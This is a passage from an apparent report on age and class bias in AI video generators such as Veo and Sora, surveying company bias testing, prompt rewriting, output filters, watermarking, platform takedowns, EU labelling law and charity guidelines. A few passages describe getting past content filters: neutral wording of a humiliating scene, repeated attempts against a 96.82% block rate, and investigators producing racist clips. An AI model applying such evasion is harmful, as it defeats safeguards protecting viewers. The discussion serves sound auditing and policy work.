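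A study of images of objects shows one way to do this. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), community members attended workshops with a partner they already felt comfortable with. They looked at generated images and real photographs of items such as guide canes, one at a time, and discussed which ones a media company should show. The researchers drew on their comments to develop criteria for scoring the images. They also tried adding a community member's description to the prompt. The images improved, but every one they reviewed still had at least one error, such as wrongly arranged keys on a braille notetaker.

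Older people have also judged generated images, though of kitchens rather than of older people. In *Inclusive Kitchen Design for Older Adults* (2026), 33 people, including 12 older adults with mild cognitive impairment and 17 carers or care partners, compared six pairs of kitchens. Each pair showed a standard kitchen and a version that AI had modified for people with memory or attention difficulties. Participants chose the kitchen that seemed easier and safer to use and rated their confidence. The same format would work for two clips of an older tenant, with participants choosing the one that portrays her as capable. Researchers would need to report older people's and carers' answers separately, because older people may see interference in what carers consider help.

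No published study appears to have asked social housing tenants to judge or design generated video. Researchers could hold a workshop where tenants watch generated clips of "a tenant in a council flat" alongside footage that residents had filmed themselves. They could then turn the tenants' objections into questions for coders, such as whether the tenant in the clip speaks for herself and whether the clip presents damp as her fault. Tenants may well disagree about details such as mould, which someone campaigning for repairs may want shown and a neighbour may be tired of seeing.

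## What developers, platforms and regulators do

Google and OpenAI test their video models before release, and Google has checked at least one model for age bias. But neither company publishes enough to show how its models portray older people, and neither mentions class in its documents on recent models. Most of their safeguards deal with violence, sexual content, hate and the misuse of real people's faces.

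Those safeguards do not cover some degrading clips. For example, a clip could show a fictional 75-year-old woman in a filthy council flat who can't work her phone and cries while her grandson laughs at her. It would threaten nobody, show no real person and probably be lawful.

### What the companies publish about bias

In *Veo*, its technical report on Veo 3, Google describes a test in which it generated 16 clips for each of 140 professions, 2,240 in all, and sorted the people in them by perceived skin tone, age and gender. It also examined age and gender together, because earlier generative models had tended to give women younger faces.

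The only result Google gives in the report is that the model "appears to skew towards lighter skin tones" when the prompt doesn't mention race. Google gives no percentage for this and no results for age or gender, although 2,240 clips are enough to estimate the share of older people across those professions to within about two percentage points. The 16 clips for each profession are too few to judge it individually, since a profession with no older people in its clips could still have a true rate of up to 19%.

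Google doesn't mention age, which could mean that Veo 3 showed a reasonable mix of ages, but the report doesn't include enough information to tell. Such a mix would be unlike the results for the seven models that Potter and colleagues audited, which all favoured younger people. Google also used the 140 professions to check whether Veo obeys prompts that name a group. This tests whether "an elderly plumber" produces an old plumber, but not whether he looks competent.

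In a smaller, qualitative test, Google looked for similar scenes that Veo portrayed differently depending on who was in them. It found what it calls "semantic bias", in which particular words lead Veo to show particular groups without good reason. Google doesn't list the words, so outsiders can't tell whether they include ones associated with poverty, such as "tenant" or "food stamps". Google also warns that video can exaggerate movement and gestures in ways that reinforce biases, but its report gives no measurements of this.

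Kapwing found no white people among Veo 3's cashiers, but this is compatible with Google's finding that Veo skews towards lighter skin. Kapwing labelled ethnicity rather than skin tone, and the mostly Asian people it saw in such jobs may have had light skin. Neither finding shows how large Veo's skew is.

Google's documents on newer models contain less about bias. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) repeats the finding about lighter skin without adding figures. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) reports that model's win rate against a related model (54.6% over 1,000 prompts), but refers readers to the Veo 3 card for most safety matters. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, has entries for Veo 3 and Veo 3.1 Lite but no separate one for Veo 3.1.

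| Document | What it reports about bias | Age | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 report and model card | Lighter skin by default; some words linked to particular groups | Tested, but no result given | Not mentioned |
| Veo 3.1 Lite card | Refers to the Veo 3 card | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Gemini Omni Flash card, May 2026 | Nothing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Sora 2 system card | Nothing | Only in connection with minors | Not mentioned |

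OpenAI has put more effort into distinguishing children from adults than into anything about old age. The *Sora System Card* (2024), which covers the first Sora, describes a test of OpenAI's under-18 detector on 4,974 images. Outside testers also gave OpenAI feedback on bias.

An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company was researching how to change its training data and adjust users' prompts to make Sora's videos less biased, but OpenAI declined to give details. WIRED's *OpenAI’s Sora Is Plagued by Sexist, Racist, and Ableist Biases* (2025) reports that the vast majority of people in the 250 clips it examined, especially women, looked between 18 and 40. Only the political and religious leader categories had more people over 40 than under 40. Without figures from OpenAI, it is unclear whether its research changed this pattern in Sora 2.

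WIRED also noticed that the titles Sora gave its clips often described disabled people as "inspiring" or "empowering", although they were doing nothing remarkable. An auditor who looks only at the images would miss this praise because it appears in the titles. Some language models similarly praised older characters for ordinary competence.

### Training data and prompt rewriting

Developers first apply safeguards to the training data. Google filters Veo's training videos for safety and quality and removes captions that are unsafe or contain personal information. OpenAI removed the most explicit, violent and otherwise sensitive material, including some hate symbols, from the first Sora's training data.

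These filters would leave in ordinary footage of an old woman crying in a shabby flat. They should, because the harm comes from how often such scenes appear and how rarely other scenes of older people do. Google also removes near-duplicate videos, which could help a little. If a stock library held 50 almost identical clips of a lonely woman at a window, the model would learn from fewer of them, but 50 clips of different lonely women might all stay in.

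Google says it reviews who appears in the training data with fairness in mind, but doesn't say what it found or whether it changed anything. OpenAI's first Sora system card lists a data partnership with the stock-footage company Shutterstock, which may help explain why Sora's clips looked like stock images to several researchers who spoke to WIRED.

After training, developers can next reduce stereotypes by rewriting users' prompts. Google Cloud recommends Veo's prompt rewriter because detailed prompts produce better videos, and its instructions don't mention fairness. OpenAI has used rewriting for safety, listing "prompt transformations" in its first Sora system card among the measures against sexual content. This makes it more plausible, but doesn't prove, that rewriting gave the Sora 2 app's depression clips their hopeful endings.

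A prompt rewriter could improve the council flat clip by tidying the room or having the grandson help instead of laughing. This would be easiest if the user had typed only "an old woman in a council flat". A user who asked for the laughter would notice it was missing, and Google says it develops Veo to follow users' requests as closely as possible.

Companies have reason to be wary of such corrections after Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in 2024. Google said it had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts where a range was wrong. WIRED quotes a warning in the first Sora system card that "overcorrections can be equally harmful".

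That comparison seems too strong for the default depiction of age. If a prompt says only "a tenant", showing a 75-year-old in some clips contradicts neither the prompt nor history. The Gemini episode is a reason to check what a prompt rules out before adding to it, but it doesn't justify keeping people in their twenties as the default.

Some researchers suspect that OpenAI deliberately made Sora obscure people to reduce bias. When WIRED asked for "a person walking" or "a person running", Sora often showed figures from behind, in silhouette or as a pair of legs. If the researchers are right, this method hides a skewed default without showing older people more often.

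Developers who use Veo 2 through Google Cloud can supply a negative prompt, which lists things the model should leave out, such as "clutter" or "walking frame". They can also fix the seed, the number that determines the starting noise. An auditor could use the same seed for "a tenant in her kitchen" and "a homeowner in her kitchen", so that less of the difference between the clips would come from chance. The only age-related setting controls whether children may appear.

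### Refused prompts and real people's faces

Veo checks whether a prompt breaks its rules before generating anything. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* lists the reasons Veo blocks material, including violence, hate, sexual content, "toxic" and "vulgar" content, children and celebrities. The list has no category for stereotypes, age or class.

A prompt for the council flat clip would probably pass a filter, because a dirty room, a phone, tears and laughter are not forbidden. The filter might block the prompt if the user added an insult, but a user can easily describe a humiliating scene in neutral words.

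OpenAI argues in its first Sora system card that preventing every clip that could cause harm in some context is neither practical nor advisable. It gives the example of a protest scene, which can be legitimate creative work or, with a false caption, disinformation. The same argument applies to the scene of the old woman and her grandson, because a filter that blocked it would also block its use in a drama about the abuse of older people.

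The rules are much stricter about real people. When Sora 2 launched, OpenAI blocked users from generating videos of public figures from text, and let other real people appear only if they had opted in. According to SecurityBrief UK, it later let users animate photographs of family and friends if they said they had their subjects' consent. Google DeepMind restricted Gemini Omni Flash's ability to change what people say in existing videos while the company worked out how to offer this safely.

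Likeness rules like these might have stopped the "free house" clip, whose maker animated a photograph of real migrants, but they don't protect the invented woman in the council flat. OpenAI's policy on Sora also forbids content that harasses or defames others, but she has no reputation to damage and can't complain. Real tenants who resemble her have the best grounds to object, but likeness rules give them no way to do so.

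### Checks on the finished clip

OpenAI checks finished Sora 2 clips with a model trained to reason about its content policies, part of a wider system that scans video frames, audio transcripts and scene descriptions. In principle, this system could detect that a clip invites viewers to laugh at a crying woman. But the model checks for policy breaches, and the Sora 2 system card doesn't list demeaning portrayals of old or poor people as a breach.

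OpenAI tested these checks with thousands of prompts that people had written to defeat them. In the category for extremism and hate, the checks stopped 96.82% of the unsafe clips and let through 99.11% of the harmless ones. The results cover only what OpenAI counts as hate, and OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether that includes clips mocking benefit claimants.

Even when the blocking rate is high, a user who keeps trying may succeed. If each attempt had an independent 3.18% chance of getting through, someone who made 22 attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, repeated attempts are not fully independent, and OpenAI says it penalises users who break the rules.

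Outside tests found failures, but their results can't be used to calculate a rate comparable to OpenAI's. Ekō's investigators used teenage accounts on Sora 2 to generate racist caricatures, and the app's feed recommended antisemitic and degrading videos to those accounts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found racist clips with what appeared to be a Veo watermark. If openly racist material can get past the filters, less obvious insults to older women should get past them easily too.

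A company that filters out degrading portrayals might do more harm than good. Suppose that 10,000 clips of older people include 100 degrading ones, and that the filter blocks 95% of those and 3% of the rest. It would block 95 degrading clips and 297 harmless ones, so about three in four blocked clips would be harmless. It would also remove about 4% of all the clips of older people, who are already scarce in generated video.

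Outsiders can observe some of this filtering. Google Cloud explains that when Veo returns fewer videos than a developer requested, its safety filters have blocked the rest. An auditor could request equal numbers of clips of "an elderly tenant" and "an elderly homeowner" and compare how many of each are missing. Such tests are getting cheaper. Nangia reports a 30% lower price for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash.

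### Watermarks and what they can prove

Once a clip leaves the app, the main safeguard is a mark that shows where it came from. Google's watermark, SynthID, is a pattern in the picture and sound that viewers don't notice but software can detect. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) reports that the Omni model adds it by default. People can check a clip for the mark in the Gemini app, according to Google DeepMind's *Creating your prompts*.

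OpenAI attached C2PA metadata, a signed record of a file's origin, to Sora's videos. The metadata is stored in the file, so a screen recording of the video doesn't include it. Visible watermarks are easier to notice, but they can be cropped out, and companies don't always require them. OpenAI let paying users of the first Sora download videos without a watermark after artists said it hampered their work.

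In a note of 23 March 2026, the month it announced Sora's closure, OpenAI described the marks it put on Sora videos. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, every video carried both visible and invisible signs of its origin. SecurityBrief UK says a moving watermark with the creator's name appeared on "many" videos.

Fact-checkers already use invisible watermarks. Full Fact found one, SynthID, in the footage and audio of the fake cost-of-living protest that spread in May 2026, and notes that Google's and OpenAI's tools both add it. For the clip of England flags on balconies, Full Fact relied on visible mistakes and audio glitches.

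A SynthID watermark is strong evidence that someone used one of these companies' tools, but its absence proves little, because the maker may have used another company's generator or damaged the watermark by editing. The watermark also doesn't reveal the prompt, so it can't show whether the maker of the council flat clip asked for the dirt and tears or the model added them.

A mark showing that a video is AI-generated would help viewers who thought the old woman was real. It might do little about the portrayal's effect on viewers, since telling people in the 2024 experiment that AI had made the pictures of Middle Eastern men had no significant effect on their answers. Viewers also have to see the mark, and the copies of the Atlanta food-stamp interview had lost their label.

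### Reports and removals

Viewers can report clips to the platform where they see them, and sometimes to the developer. Sora 2's app had a reporting tool, and OpenAI used both automated detection and human reviewers. For Veo, Google Cloud's *Vertex AI video generation prompt guide* directs people to a form for reporting suspected abuse and inappropriate or inaccurate output.

After reporters from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism contacted TikTok, the platform removed the 23 videos and permanently banned several accounts. It said that three of the accounts had made sales through TikTok Shop. The United Nations also acted on its AI "re-enactments" after reporters got in touch.

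TikTok also told the Bureau that it removes 99% of violating content before any user reports it. That figure covers only violations TikTok has identified, so a racist clip that both its systems and its users overlook doesn't lower the percentage.

The removed videos broke TikTok's rules, and many of the clips in the investigation showed violence against migrants. The council flat clip contains no violence or slur, so to remove it a moderator would have to decide that mocking one invented woman amounts to hatred of a group. Some moderators might, especially if the caption said "typical council tenant". Moderators would almost never remove a benevolently ageist clip, such as one of a sweet grandmother whose family makes all her decisions, because few people would report it.

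### Labelling law and the gap around stereotypes

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies that provide a video generator to mark its output so that software can detect it as artificial. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Act's 2026 amendment gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply for generators already on the market. The requirement covers videos of invented people as well as real ones, but it doesn't require a label that viewers can see.

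People and organisations that use a generator professionally must also tell viewers when a clip is a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or altered material that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Atlanta interview would probably qualify if its maker came under the Act, because it shows the logo of a real television station. A clip of an invented woman in an invented flat may not qualify, although a regulator could argue that a realistic council estate resembles an existing place.

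Two exceptions weaken this duty for the clips described here. It doesn't apply to people who make videos for purely personal, non-professional reasons, and obviously satirical or fictional work needs only a notice that doesn't spoil it. A housing charity would have to consider the rule before publishing a realistic clip of a tenant, but someone who posted the same clip as a private joke would not.

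Neither duty restricts what a clip may imply about old or poor people. The Act also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or social or economic situation to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but portraying a group as helpless or dirty does not by itself fall under that ban.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks to fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on age, social origin and property, among other grounds. Large numbers of clips mocking council tenants could therefore count as a risk that a platform has to address, but the Act doesn't make any individual clip illegal.

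Britain's advertising code, which is an industry code and not a statute, deals with stereotypes directly. It bans gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm or serious or widespread offence, and it tells advertisers to take particular care not to offend on listed grounds, which include age but not class. The code would cover a housing charity's advert but not a joke posted on TikTok by an ordinary user.

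### Rules that charities and aid bodies set themselves

Guidance for aid organisations goes further than these laws because it covers how people are portrayed. The UN peacekeeping department's ban on photorealistic scenes of suffering would rule out the council flat clip even if the clip were clearly labelled as AI-generated. Under Bond's advice on community approval, tenants could reject the clip before anyone else saw it.

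These rules depend on people checking how a picture portrays its subjects before it is published. A charity that publishes a few videos a year can realistically do this, but it would be impossible for every clip on TikTok. The UN rules bind only the department's own staff, and Bond's advice is voluntary. A housing association that wanted the same protection could make tenants' approval a condition of its contract with its video producer.
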